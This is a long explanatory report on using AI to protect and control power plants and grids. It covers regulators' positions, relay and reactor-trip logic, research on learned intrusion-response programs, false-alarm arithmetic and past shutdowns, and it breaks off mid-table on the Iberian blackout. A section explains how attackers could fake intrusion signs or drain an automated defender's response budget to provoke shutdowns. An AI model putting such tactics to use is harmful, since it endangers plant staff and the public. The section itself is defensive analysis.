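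According to the paper, no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. An owner therefore can't simply claim that an AI protection function fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the best figure ONR accepts for a single computer-based system. Testing could in principle support a claim of lower reliability, but the regulators doubt testing alone could give significant assurance about most AI systems. They expect the evidence of safety to come mainly from the surrounding design, such as conventional equipment that restricts the AI's outputs to a safe range. They also say engineers should use the simplest technology that does the job, which may mean not using AI.

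They do not oppose AI in every risky task. For example, if a robot handled radioactive material in a sealed box, the benefit of reducing workers' radiation dose might far outweigh the small risk of the robot damaging the box.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since looked for gaps in its own rules, in a review published in October 2024 that covered its regulations and more than 500 guides. The NRC says the review found the existing framework "generally sufficient", but Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that it identified 71 guides with possible gaps. Some of these guides assume that a person will carry out a task, and others describe test programmes that may leave out AI. Nuclear Engineering International explains that guides on keeping control-room air breathable might need to focus on protecting equipment if a plant ran without staff.

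Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece, criticises the regulator for saying that its existing rules are enough while admitting that it has none for AI. These positions are compatible, because a rule requiring safety systems to be reliable applies whatever technology they use. The criticism is stronger on practical guidance, since Dennis acknowledges that without it, applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete. His working group preferred new guidance to new regulations, and considered leaving everything unchanged one of the less desirable options.

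The NRC and two national laboratories held a mock review of an AI application to learn what a real one would involve. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the test case, a program that diagnoses faults in equipment for purifying liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. The program compares sensor readings with a physics-based model and calculates which component or sensor has probably failed. The reviewers asked how the developers had set the alarm threshold, what would happen if a faulty sensor were removed, and how the program would fit into maintenance procedures. One conclusion was that the most accurate model may not produce the safest system. For example, an accurate model that staff misread could be worse than a cruder one they understand. The report on the exercise was still a draft in March 2026.

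In May 2026 the NRC (2026) described a way to decide how closely to examine software that monitors equipment. The level of scrutiny depends on how important the equipment is to safety, what the software does, what its failure could cause and how proven the technology is. A framework for machine learning in such monitoring was still in development.

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, examined two proposed uses of AI with nuclear companies and found no fundamental conflict with existing rules. Both involved analysing images, so the result doesn't show that AI could run a reactor. ONR wants the industry to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences, and suggests extra protection until a new system has been shown to work reliably. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a similar exercise on AI that looks for anomalies in live reactor data. Nuclear News' *OECD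 NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants discussed using such AI to justify running a reactor closer to its limits. They insisted on several different barriers and suggested checking the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model. They also concluded that being able to explain the AI's output would not be enough for the most serious uses.

### Rules for the grid

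In North America, NERC's mandatory grid standards mostly regulate people and results, regardless of the software used. They require certified operators in the main real-time control positions, and they require the companies that run the grid to assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes. A company can use AI to advise its certified operators but not to replace them. If the AI fails, the company still has to make the assessment.

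NERC's security standards also apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the main grid within 15 minutes. They would probably cover an AI system that sends commands to a large power station, but probably not one that forecasts next week's demand. Coverage depends on what the system can do, regardless of its intended use.

These rules do not prohibit automatic control. Grid computers have sent power stations small adjustments every few seconds for decades, because people could not do it fast enough. ERCOT describes a more limited role for AI in live operation, in which machine learning can give operators information and recommendations so they can decide faster.

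### Why protection stays simple

A protective relay is a device that measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. A common type trips faster as the current rises. One standard formula for the delay in seconds is

*t* = *k* × 0.14 / ((*I*/*I*ₛ)^0.02 − 1),

where *I* is the current, *I*ₛ is the current at which the relay starts timing, and *k* is a setting that the engineer chooses.

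Suppose a relay near some houses has *k* set to 0.1 and another, closer to the power station, has *k* set to 0.2. If a fault raises the current to ten times *I*ₛ at both relays, the first trips after about 0.3 seconds. The second would trip after about 0.6 seconds, but by then the first has cleared the fault, so only the houses lose power. If the first relay fails, the second trips as a backup, but more customers lose power.

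This arrangement works because engineers can calculate both delays in advance. A technician can then feed a test current into each relay and time its response. If a learned model in the second relay occasionally tripped after 0.2 seconds, it would cut off a whole district for a fault in one street. Ordinary tests might never reveal the early trip, because it could depend on an unusual combination of measurements.

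Reactor trip systems also use fixed limits, usually with several separate measuring channels. In a common design, the reactor shuts down when two of four channels detect a dangerous reading. Suppose that, in a given period, each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing a real danger. If the channels fail independently, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 6 in 10,000, and the chance of missing the danger is about 4 in a million. Four copies of one learned model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so requiring two to agree would help much less. At worst, all four would make exactly the same mistakes, and both figures would be 1 in 100, as with a single channel.

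Simple logic is also easier for people to supervise. The three nuclear regulators note that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and readily notice when one isn't working as expected.

But simple protection systems can make mistakes. Around 2020, roughly 7 percent of the protection operations that North American companies reported to NERC were mistakes, often because of wrong settings. Fixed rules can also trip many generators in quick succession, as happened in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Engineers can usually find the rule that caused such trips, though, and correct it.

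### Arguments for learned control

Probably the best argument for using AI to control small generators and batteries is that modern grids have so many of them. An operator can telephone ten large power stations but not 100,000 home batteries. Even 30 batteries that can each only charge or discharge have more than a billion possible combinations of settings. Conventional optimisation software can handle many such problems, but a learned model may find good settings faster or work better when nobody has an accurate description of every device. Utility Dive reports that utilities are turning to AI as growing demand threatens reliability.

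When a large generator fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall within a fraction of a second, far too quickly for a person to respond. This is another common argument for using AI, but the response only has to be automatic, which doesn't have to involve learning. Under a simple rule called droop control, a generator increases its output in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a typical setting on a 60-hertz grid, a fall of 0.06 hertz raises output by 2 percent of the generator's capacity. The generator needs only its own measurement of frequency, so the rule keeps working if the communications network fails.

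Learned protection may be most useful where fixed limits are becoming less reliable. A traditional generator can supply a fault with several times its normal current, which a relay easily detects. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics that often limit the current to about 1.2 times normal, so a relay set to trip at twice normal would not trip. A broken power line on dry ground may also draw too little current to trip a relay, yet still start a fire or electrocute someone. The IEEE committee lists neural networks as an emerging method for this kind of fault.

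### Arguments against it

Learned protection is difficult mainly because dangerous faults are rare and varied. A model may be trained on millions of hours of normal operation but only a few examples of the faults that matter most, and simulated faults may not resemble the next real one. A model that controls thousands of devices can also make the same mistake on all of them at once, which the N−1 rule doesn't cover.

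Adding a learned detector to an existing relay would not eliminate mistaken shutdowns. If either device can trip the line, the detector may catch faults that the relay misses, but it also adds false alarms. For example, a relay that trips by mistake once in ten years and a detector that does so once a year would together cause about 11 mistaken trips a decade. If both devices have to detect a fault before the line trips, there will be fewer mistaken trips, but a faulty line will stay connected when the detector doesn't recognise the fault.

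It is therefore easier to justify letting a learned controller choose how much power each battery supplies, within limits enforced by a conventional relay, than letting it replace the relay. Power companies could test learned protection by running it alongside working relays for several years, without letting it trip anything, and recording each time its decision differs from the relay's. Serious faults are rare on any one line, so the companies would probably have to pool their records to learn much from the test.

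## How does an AI security system decide to shut equipment down?

A protective relay trips when a current crosses a limit, but no sensor directly measures an intrusion, so an AI security program has to estimate from indirect signs whether someone has broken in. It should stop equipment only if the likely harm from an attack outweighs the harm from stopping it. Most public detail on how such programs decide comes from research prototypes tested on simulated or replica networks, and the products on sale in 2026 seem to do much less.

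The prototypes repeat a short cycle, often every 30 seconds:

1. Collect data, such as the number of messages passing between computers.
2. Update an estimate of how far an intruder has got.
3. Compare the expected costs of the available responses.
4. Choose one, which may be to keep watching, isolate a computer, reset a controller or stop the equipment.

### Estimating how far an intruder has got

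Researchers usually describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the program has only clues to the true situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions taken now.

One example is *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, which Duc Huy Le and Rolf Stadler of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published in September 2026. Their model plant has three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and has to take over a supervisory computer before tampering with a tank.

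Each supervisory computer is at one of five stages of attack: the attacker has not discovered it, has discovered it, has scanned it for weaknesses, has broken into it, or has learned how it controls the tanks. Each tank process is either normal or corrupted. Together with the attacker's latest action, this gives 7,500 possible states. The defender has seven options: watch, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots a machine and changes its address and passwords, which shuts the intruder out but can briefly interrupt the plant.

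The program gives each state a probability, and researchers call the full set of probabilities a belief. If *b*(*r*) is the old probability of state *r*, the new probability of state *s* is

*b*′(*s*) = *Z*(*o* | *s*, *d*) × Σ*ᵣ* *T*(*s* | *r*, *d*) *b*(*r*) / *η*.

Here *T* is the probability that the plant moves from state *r* to state *s* when the defender takes action *d*, and *Z* is the probability of seeing the data *o* in state *s*. Dividing by *η* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program works out where the attacker could have got to, then gives more weight to the states in which the latest data is most likely.

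Suppose the program puts the probability that a tank is corrupted at 5 percent, and there is a 2 percent chance that an attacker corrupts a normal tank in the next half-minute. Before any new data arrive, the probability rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9 percent. The program then records a burst of messages that is eight times as likely if the tank is corrupted as if it is normal. The new probability is

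8 × 0.069 / (8 × 0.069 + 0.931) ≈ 37 percent.

Doing this for all 7,500 states at every step would take too much computation, so Le and Stadler used an approximation called a particle filter. It keeps 500 sampled states, moves each one forward according to the model, and gives more weight to those that fit the new data. If a tank is corrupted in 150 of the 500 samples, the estimated probability is 30 percent.

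Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the program can update its estimate only by using a model of how the attacker behaves. If the model describes attackers who go straight for the tanks, the estimate may be badly wrong for an attacker who waits for weeks.

### Putting a price on a shutdown

A probability alone doesn't tell the program what to do, so the designers also assign costs. Le and Stadler used these:

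| Situation or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into a computer | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned how a computer controls the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| A tank process is corrupted | 10 per period |
| Defender resets a computer | 2 each time |
| Defender resets a tank process | 3 each time |

If *Cₜ* is the sum of these costs in period *t*, the program tries to minimise the expected total

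*J* = E[*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*₁₀₀],

which covers 100 half-minute periods, or 50 minutes. For example, if the attacker has broken into one computer and corrupted one tank, and the defender resets that tank, the cost for the period is 1.5 + 10 + 3 = 14.5.

For comparison, the researchers also tried a simple threshold rule, which resets a tank when the expected cost of corruption in the current period is greater than the cost of a reset. If *p* is the probability of corruption, this means

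10*p* > 3, or *p* > 30 percent.

The tank in the example would therefore be reset, even though it has only a 37 percent chance of being corrupted. This is sensible if a reset causes little disruption. Surprisingly, the same rule would not reset a supervisory computer that an attacker had certainly broken into, because the penalty for leaving it alone is 1.5 and the penalty for a reset is 2.

If a stop costs *K* and corruption costs *L* per period, the rule stops the process when the probability of corruption, *p*, is greater than *K*/*L*. With *L* at 10, raising the cost of a stop from 3 to 9 would raise the threshold from 30 to 90 percent. If a stop cost more than 10, the rule would never stop the process, even when corruption was certain.

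That would be absurd if the corruption could continue for hours, and it happens because the rule counts only one half-minute of harm. If the corruption would otherwise last *n* periods, a better rule is

*p* > *K*/(*nL*).

For a tank that would stay corrupted for ten periods, the threshold falls from 30 to 3 percent. If stopping the generator at the imaginary gas-fired station costs 300 on the same scale, and an intruder would otherwise have control for half an hour, or 60 periods, the threshold is 300/600, or 50 percent. If the owner assumed an hour of control instead, the threshold would fall to 25 percent.

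The decision to stop a generator could therefore depend as much on the owner's assumptions about costs as on anything the AI learned. Le and Stadler set a high cost for corruption to prioritize process safety, but their figures are not estimates of injuries or money. They also give a reset the same cost at any time, whereas the harm from stopping a generator depends on the state of the grid.

### Tests on a replica plant

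Le and Stadler simulated their plant in software, with separate programs acting as the computers, controllers and tanks. Simulated staff used the network normally while an automated attacker tried to reach the tanks. The defending program received only six numbers every 30 seconds, all counts of packets (small units of network data). One count covered packets passing between parts of the network, three covered those between each supervisory computer and the office network, and two covered those between each controller and the supervisory computers.

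The researchers recorded 40,000 half-minute periods over 14 days to learn what an attack looks like in these numbers. They measured only how the numbers vary with the attacker's current action, because measuring every combination of state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or 95 years.

They then trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that lead to lower costs. Each training run covered 50,000 simulated episodes. They trained and tested the program against three attackers. One took the shortest path to the tanks, another explored the network before tampering with anything, and the third avoided machines that the defender had recently reset.

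Against all three attackers, the version with the particle filter had lower costs than two versions that used only recent packet counts. Its costs were close to those of an idealised program that had complete information about the attacker's actions. The particle-filter version also consistently beat the threshold rule in simulation, perhaps partly because it could account for harm beyond the next half-minute. Its costs were higher on the replica than in the simulator, as the researchers expected.

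This is a good result for a program that takes six numbers as input, but it is little evidence of whether the program would be safe in a real plant. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, which would restrict what a defender may do. They tested one small network and modeled every action as taking effect immediately. They plan to add safety constraints and test the method on industrial equipment with a partner.

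Every test also included an attack, so the results don't show how often the program would interrupt a tank in a year without attacks, which is probably most years at most plants.

Pogorelec suggests using the estimates without the automatic resets. A screen could show staff the probability that an attacker has broken into each computer, and they could decide how to respond. The screen would not need reinforcement learning.

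### Why most alarms would be false

A year contains 1,051,200 half-minute periods. Suppose that an attack is under way in only one of them, and that a security program detects an attack 99 percent of the time and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 harmless periods. This sounds accurate, but the program would raise about 105 false alarms a year. The probability that any given alarm is real would be

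0.99 / (0.99 + 105.1) ≈ 0.9 percent.

If every alarm stopped the generator, it would shut down by mistake about every three and a half days. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that false alarms in power grids and water plants can be as disruptive as the attacks the software is supposed to prevent.

For an alarm to have even odds of being real, the expected number of false alarms has to equal the expected number of true ones. If *f* is the false-alarm rate,

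1,051,199 × *f* = 0.99,

so *f* is about 1 in 1.06 million. This is about 106 times lower than the original rate. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the rate would have to be about 1 in 9.6 million, or one false alarm every nine years. Even the 30 percent threshold for resetting a tank would require a rate of about 1 in 455,000.

Detecting more attacks would hardly help, because the program already catches 99 percent of them. Combining evidence can help much more. With these figures, one alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900. If an attack lasted for two periods and the errors in each were independent, a second alarm would multiply the odds by 9,900 again, raising the probability of an attack from 0.9 percent to about 99 percent.

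But errors in neighbouring periods are rarely independent. The contractor who logs in at three in the morning might work for an hour and produce the same suspicious signs in 120 consecutive periods. A program that treated these as 120 separate pieces of evidence would rate the contractor as almost certainly an intruder, even though one call to the contractor would provide better evidence than all 120 periods together.

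A program trained only on attacks could make this problem worse, since it might learn to treat every hour of data as part of an attack. Its designers can correct for this by adding long quiet periods, maintenance visits, failed sensors and forgotten passwords to the training data.

### A learned policy behind a safety shield

Mohamed Chahine Ghanem of Keele University describes a program with milder responses in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (October 2026), which avoids part of the false-alarm problem. The program mostly changes how closely it watches the plant and how hard it is to log in. It can also set up decoy files, check commands to controllers more strictly and propose restricting parts of the network.

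As in the Simplex design, a separate monitor, here called a safety shield, can replace a proposed action with a harmless fallback, such as leaving the defences as they are. For example, the shield blocks unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems and any action that would delay control messages too much.

Every permitted action also has to be in a catalogue that specifies which equipment it affects, how long it may last, who must approve it and how to undo it. Recording more data at one gateway for 30 minutes is specific enough to qualify, but "block suspicious traffic" is too vague unless someone has defined the traffic, the time limit and the approval.

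At the gas-fired station, such a program might ask the contractor for a second proof of identity at login and record the session. When the contractor changed the controller's code, the program might compare the change with approved maintenance work and alert the staff. It could propose blocking further changes, but a person would have to approve the block. If the work turned out to be legitimate, the program would return to normal, and the generator would have kept running throughout.

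Ghanem tested the method on a simulated factory with 120 employees and 74 devices, including 12 controllers. An attacker used AI to write a convincing maintenance email, stole a password, logged in remotely and tried to change a controller's program. He compared four strategies in 1,000 simulated attacks.

| Strategy | Attacks that affected the process | Average time to contain an attack | False alarms per day |
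|---|---|---|---|
| Existing defences | 24.7% | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Closer monitoring of key points | 13.1% | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Responses triggered by fixed thresholds | 7.1% | 145 minutes | 22 |
| Learned policy with shield | 3.3% | 90 minutes | 11 |

The learned policy did better than fixed thresholds on all three measures. Ghanem attributes this to the policy combining several weak signs before acting, while separate thresholds react to each sign on its own. If each strategy faced all 1,000 attacks, chance would probably change the 3.3 percent figure by only about one percentage point either way.

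The larger uncertainty is whether the simulated factory resembles a real one. The simulation assumes that data from the gateways and the engineers' computer are reliable, and that the policy was trained on representative attacks. Ghanem recommends starting in advisory mode at less well-equipped sites, and says the next step is testing in more realistic environments.

The 11 false alarms a day are also acceptable in this simulation only because each one sends a harmless event to an analyst for review, and reviewing all 11 might take an hour or two. Eleven unnecessary generator stops a day would be intolerable. The results therefore support automatic changes to monitoring and logins much better than they support automatic shutdowns. The shield doesn't prevent shutdowns caused by false alarms, because it checks whether an action breaks the plant's rules, not whether the intruder is real.

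### Programs compared with human operators

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues compared automatic defenders with people in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). They used a cyber range, a network of virtual machines for security tests and exercises. Its 37 machines represented an office that orders spare parts and pays salaries, so the range contained no industrial equipment.

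An automated attacker had two hours to break into as many valuable machines as it could. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers added up the harm from the break-ins and from the disruption the defender caused. They ran 134 tests with either a program as the defender or no defender, and separately asked five people experienced in reading security logs to act as the defender.

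The table gives the average total cost when simulated staff were also using the network.

| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that takes the fastest route to the payroll machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule that reacts to every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained program | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Program trained with false and missed alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
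| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the more direct attacker, every automatic defender did worse than no defender at all. The programs did reduce the damage from break-ins, and the better of the trained programs kept it to 1,655, compared with 2,141 for the human defenders. But that program's responses added another 4,157 to the total, while the human defenders' responses added only 815.

The main reason was false alerts, which the people were better at recognising and ignoring. When there was no attacker and the simulated staff were working, each type of attack sign that the researchers tracked on a machine appeared falsely in an average of 3.3 percent of half-minute periods. That is 330 times the rate in the example of 105 false alarms a year, so the example's assumption was generous.

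Training the program with some false and missed alerts made it more cautious. It chose to wait 94 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the other trained program, and its average cost against the direct attacker fell by more than half. Including these errors in training seems an easy precaution, although the program's results still weren't close to the people's.

Five people are too few to measure human performance precisely. They also knew they were being tested, which probably made them more alert than someone on a quiet night shift, and the test didn't require anyone to restart a turbine. Still, the comparison suggests that a defender should not be judged only by the attacks it stops.

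The researchers also describe practical failures that a simulator could easily miss. Some commands never took effect, for example because a queue was full, but the program treated them as successful. In an early version, blocking a computer's traffic also blocked its alerts, so the program could no longer monitor the machine it had isolated. At a power station, a similar error could leave a program with a false estimate of which equipment was running.

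### How an attacker could provoke a shutdown

If a program stops equipment when it detects an intruder, an attacker may be able to cause a shutdown without reaching the controls. The attacker would only need to create signs of an intrusion that push the program's estimate past its threshold.

Nyberg and colleagues observed a mild form of this by accident. Their more exploratory attacker scanned office computers that it could not break into. The scans still raised alerts, and the defending programs responded by blocking connections, which disrupted the network. The defenders could not stop the scans at their source because they did not control the attacker's starting point.

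The false-alarm calculation assumes that false alarms happen by chance, so it does not account for an attacker who causes them deliberately and chooses the worst moment, such as a cold evening when the grid has little spare capacity. The attacker can also probe the program beforehand. Ghanem warns that if a defence always reacts at the same threshold, knowing that threshold helps an attacker. More generally, CISA and its partners say that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data or model to cause wrong outcomes.

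A program that stops real attackers sooner is usually easier to trigger falsely. Lowering the threshold for shutting down a tank from 30 to 3 percent would catch more intrusions early, but an attacker would then need to forge much less evidence to cause a shutdown.

The simplest defence is to begin with responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as asking for a second proof of identity. An attacker gains almost nothing by provoking that request. Another defence is to require evidence from a source the attacker can't reach by the same route. For example, before stopping a turbine, the program might need a separately wired sensor to confirm that the machine is behaving abnormally. This would defeat most forged network signals, but it could also delay the response to an intruder who had changed the controller's code and not yet used it.

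Limits on the number of responses can also contain the damage. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives a program a budget for each kind of disruption, including responses made without clear evidence of an attack. If *cₜ* is the cost in period *t* and *B* is the budget, the program meets the limit in an episode when

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c_T* ≤ *B*.

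The paper's main measure of safety is the share of episodes that exceed a budget. The paper does not claim a mathematical guarantee, and it describes its budgets as test values that each organisation would have to replace with its own.

An attacker could use up the budget with false signals before starting the real attack. The program therefore needs a way to hand over to people when the budget runs out, which the paper also calls for. For a generator, even one mistaken stop may be too many, so the budget for automatic stops might have to be zero.

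Ghanem suggests adding some randomness to the defences, within safety limits, so that attackers can't learn exactly what triggers them. This makes sense for monitoring and decoys but is a poor idea for shutdowns, because engineers need to know in advance when a machine will stop, and random behaviour would make the program harder to test.

No monitor can distinguish forged signs of an intrusion from identical real ones, so none of these measures works perfectly. The only complete protection against a provoked shutdown is to give the program no command that can cause one, and to rely on staff and conventional protection if an intruder gets in.

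### What companies sell

Companies already sell products that respond automatically to threats on industrial networks, but the responses they describe are more limited than a reset or a shutdown. In October 2025, the security company Nozomi Networks released a version of its Arc software that can act against malicious files on industrial computers. Customers can set it to report, quarantine or delete such files, according to *Nozomi Arc Adds Flexible Automated Threat Prevention for OT Endpoints*.

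*Nozomi unveils automated cyber defence for industrial networks* (Mitchell, 2025) reports Nozomi's claim that its product was the first to automate responses to threats in industrial plants. The claim is doubtful, because Nozomi's competitor Darktrace was already advertising something similar. *Three Ways AI Secures OT & ICS from Cyber Attacks* (Cox-Robinson, 2024), a Darktrace blog post, describes software that cuts off only unusual or risky activity and lets the equipment keep working. Customers can choose which devices it applies to and whether a person must confirm each action. According to another Darktrace document, the software acts through firewalls and other preventative controls.

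These actions can still affect machinery. Deleting a file that an operator's screen needs could leave staff unable to see the process, and blocking a connection might cut off instructions to a controller. Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026) describes an April 2026 guide in which CISA and four other US government bodies stress that security changes in a plant can affect physical processes.

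Both companies say that their products keep disruption low. In *OT security capabilities*, for example, Darktrace promises to contain threats while "minimizing disruption to industrial processes". These sales claims don't include a figure for how often the software has interfered with something harmless. There seems to be no public documentation of a commercial product that decides by itself to stop a generator.

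Few plants appear to give AI much freedom to act. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises a survey the company co-sponsored. Only 5.0 percent of respondents were using AI agents in production for industrial security, and 11.9 percent had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Darktrace's *Chapter 3* reports on a separate survey of general security staff, in which about 9 percent of security architects and threat analysts let AI take some actions independently and about 60 percent required human approval.

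Darktrace also says that many customers, not specifically industrial ones, confirm each action at first and switch to full autonomy within weeks. A few weeks is too short a trial for a program that could stop a power station. Four weeks contain 80,640 half-minute periods. Even if the program raised no false alarms in that time, by the 3/*p* rule its owner could rule out only false-alarm rates above about 1 in 27,000 periods. A rate of 1 in 27,000 would still mean about 39 mistaken shutdowns a year.

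## What harm can a mistaken shutdown do?

A mistaken shutdown can damage a plant, strain its backup systems and expose staff to the dangers of restarting it. If many plants stop together, they can contribute to a national blackout. There seems to be no public record of an AI security program stopping a power station by mistake, so the evidence comes mostly from conventional software and protection equipment. A sudden stop affects machinery and people in much the same way whatever triggers it, so the evidence about harm also applies to AI. These cases are much weaker evidence of how often an AI program would shut down a plant by mistake.

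### Stress on the plant

Suppose the security program at the imaginary gas-fired station resets the controller at full load. The generator disconnects, and the turbine speeds up because it no longer has a load. Its protection system has to cut off the fuel within a fraction of a second. The steam still in the boiler has no outlet, so the pressure rises until relief or bypass valves open.

A sudden stop also cools hot metal unevenly. The surface cools first and would shrink, but the hotter metal beneath holds it in place. The stress at the surface is roughly

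σ = *E*α∆*T* / (1 − ν),

where *E* is the stiffness of the metal, α is the fraction by which it expands per degree, ∆*T* is the temperature difference between surface and interior, and ν measures how much the metal narrows when stretched. For ordinary steel and a difference of 50 degrees Celsius, this comes to about 170 megapascals, or two-thirds of the stress that permanently bends structural steel. One such stop is unlikely to break anything, but repeated stops can start cracks.

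GE has advised owners of its large gas turbines to count a trip (an emergency shutdown) from full load as roughly eight normal shutdowns when they plan maintenance. A four-week trial with no mistaken shutdowns could not rule out a rate of 39 a year. If all 39 were trips from full load, they would cause about as much wear as 312 normal shutdowns.

Each trip also relies on backup systems. A power station's pumps and controls often draw electricity from its own generator and have to switch to another supply when the generator stops. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 24, 2019* (2019) describes an American nuclear plant where the switch to another supply failed after a turbine trip. The main pumps that feed water to the reactor stopped. Backup systems maintained the water level and removed heat, and the operators stabilised the plant.

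If a backup like this fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, a plant that trips once a year will trip without a working backup about once in 1,000 years. At 39 trips a year, the same backup will be missing about once in 26 years. Engineers may also have certified the backup on the assumption that the plant would need it once a year at most. A trip without the backup would usually have milder consequences at a gas-fired station than at a nuclear one, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

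### The dangers of restarting

Many of the worst accidents happen when staff restart a plant. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, collects figures on this in *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*. One industry body found that safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. A 2010 study of refineries attributed half of all incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. If a refinery spent 2 percent of its time on such events, incidents would be about 49 times as likely per hour during them as during normal operation.

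The first figure is based on data from the early 1990s, and both concern chemical plants or refineries. But start-up is dangerous for reasons that apply to other kinds of plants too. Temperatures, pressures and flows all change at once. Staff also run many normally automatic systems by hand, as the Chemical Safety Board warned refineries restarting after Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

Dangers can also develop while a plant is off. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes an insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, that DuPont had shut down in November 2014. A solid formed in a pipe and blocked it. Staff spent several days finding the blockage, then used hot water to clear it and opened valves to a vent system. Toxic liquid flowed through the vents into a building, and four employees died. At a plant in Mississippi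 in 2002, steam leaked through closed valves and heated chemicals that staff had left in a column five weeks earlier. The column exploded and injured three workers.

The closest case to a reset controller is probably a 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia, which killed two people. The company was restarting a unit after a long outage to upgrade the unit's control system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new controls.

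A gas-fired station contains far fewer toxic chemicals, and some stations start up every day, so their restarts are much safer than these cases suggest. However, staff normally plan a restart. If a security program shut the station down, they would have to restart it unprepared, without knowing whether an intruder had changed a controller or the program had raised a false alarm.

### The Hatch and Triton shutdowns

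Two well-known shutdowns began with computers rather than physical danger in the plant. The first happened on 7 March 2008 at Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports that an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network that collected data from a control system. The update was meant to keep the data on the two systems the same, so when the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data too. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

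The company said that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that nobody was in danger. A control-system consultant estimated that buying replacement power typically costs about $1 million a day, but considered the unnecessary demand on the safety systems more important. Company technicians already knew that the two networks could exchange data in both directions, but had not yet fixed the problem. Engineers later physically removed the connections.

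The Hatch shutdown involved no AI, and the plant's safety logic was simple enough for engineers to trace the mistake. It might take much longer to explain why a learned model had stopped the reactor. The incident is still relevant to AI because it showed that software not authorized to stop a plant can do so if its data reach a system that is. A security program connected to both networks could create the same path.

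Such a program could also stop equipment by overloading a network. Krebs reports that Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant shut down in August 2006 after heavy data traffic on its control network locked up the controllers of two water pumps. Security software that scans devices for weaknesses also adds traffic, which old controllers may not be able to handle.

In 2017, hackers broke into a refinery and installed malware known as Triton on its safety instrumented system. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The indictment alleges that the hackers designed Triton to stop the safety system from working, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the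 refinery down twice.

*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the refinery was in Saudi Arabia and that the system began a safe shutdown when a check of its own code failed. By most accounts, staff attributed the first shutdown, in June, to an equipment fault, and only the second, in August, led investigators to the malware.

Stopping the refinery was right because it could no longer rely on its protection. The shutdowns would have looked like mistakes at first, though, since the pressures and temperatures may have been normal. This case weakens the idea that a plant should stop only when a physical measurement is dangerous. It is a weak argument for AI, since a fixed check of the code was enough. It also shows why too many false alarms are dangerous, because staff who are used to mistaken shutdowns may restart a plant while the attacker is still inside its systems.

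### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity in a blackout in which AI played no known part. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

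Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power helps keep the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

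Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) details the panel's findings. In the half hour before the collapse, operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth. They reduced exports and reconnected power lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. The collapse then took about 90 seconds. The last time in the table comes from the trade publication Digital Substation.

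| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises across Spain as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
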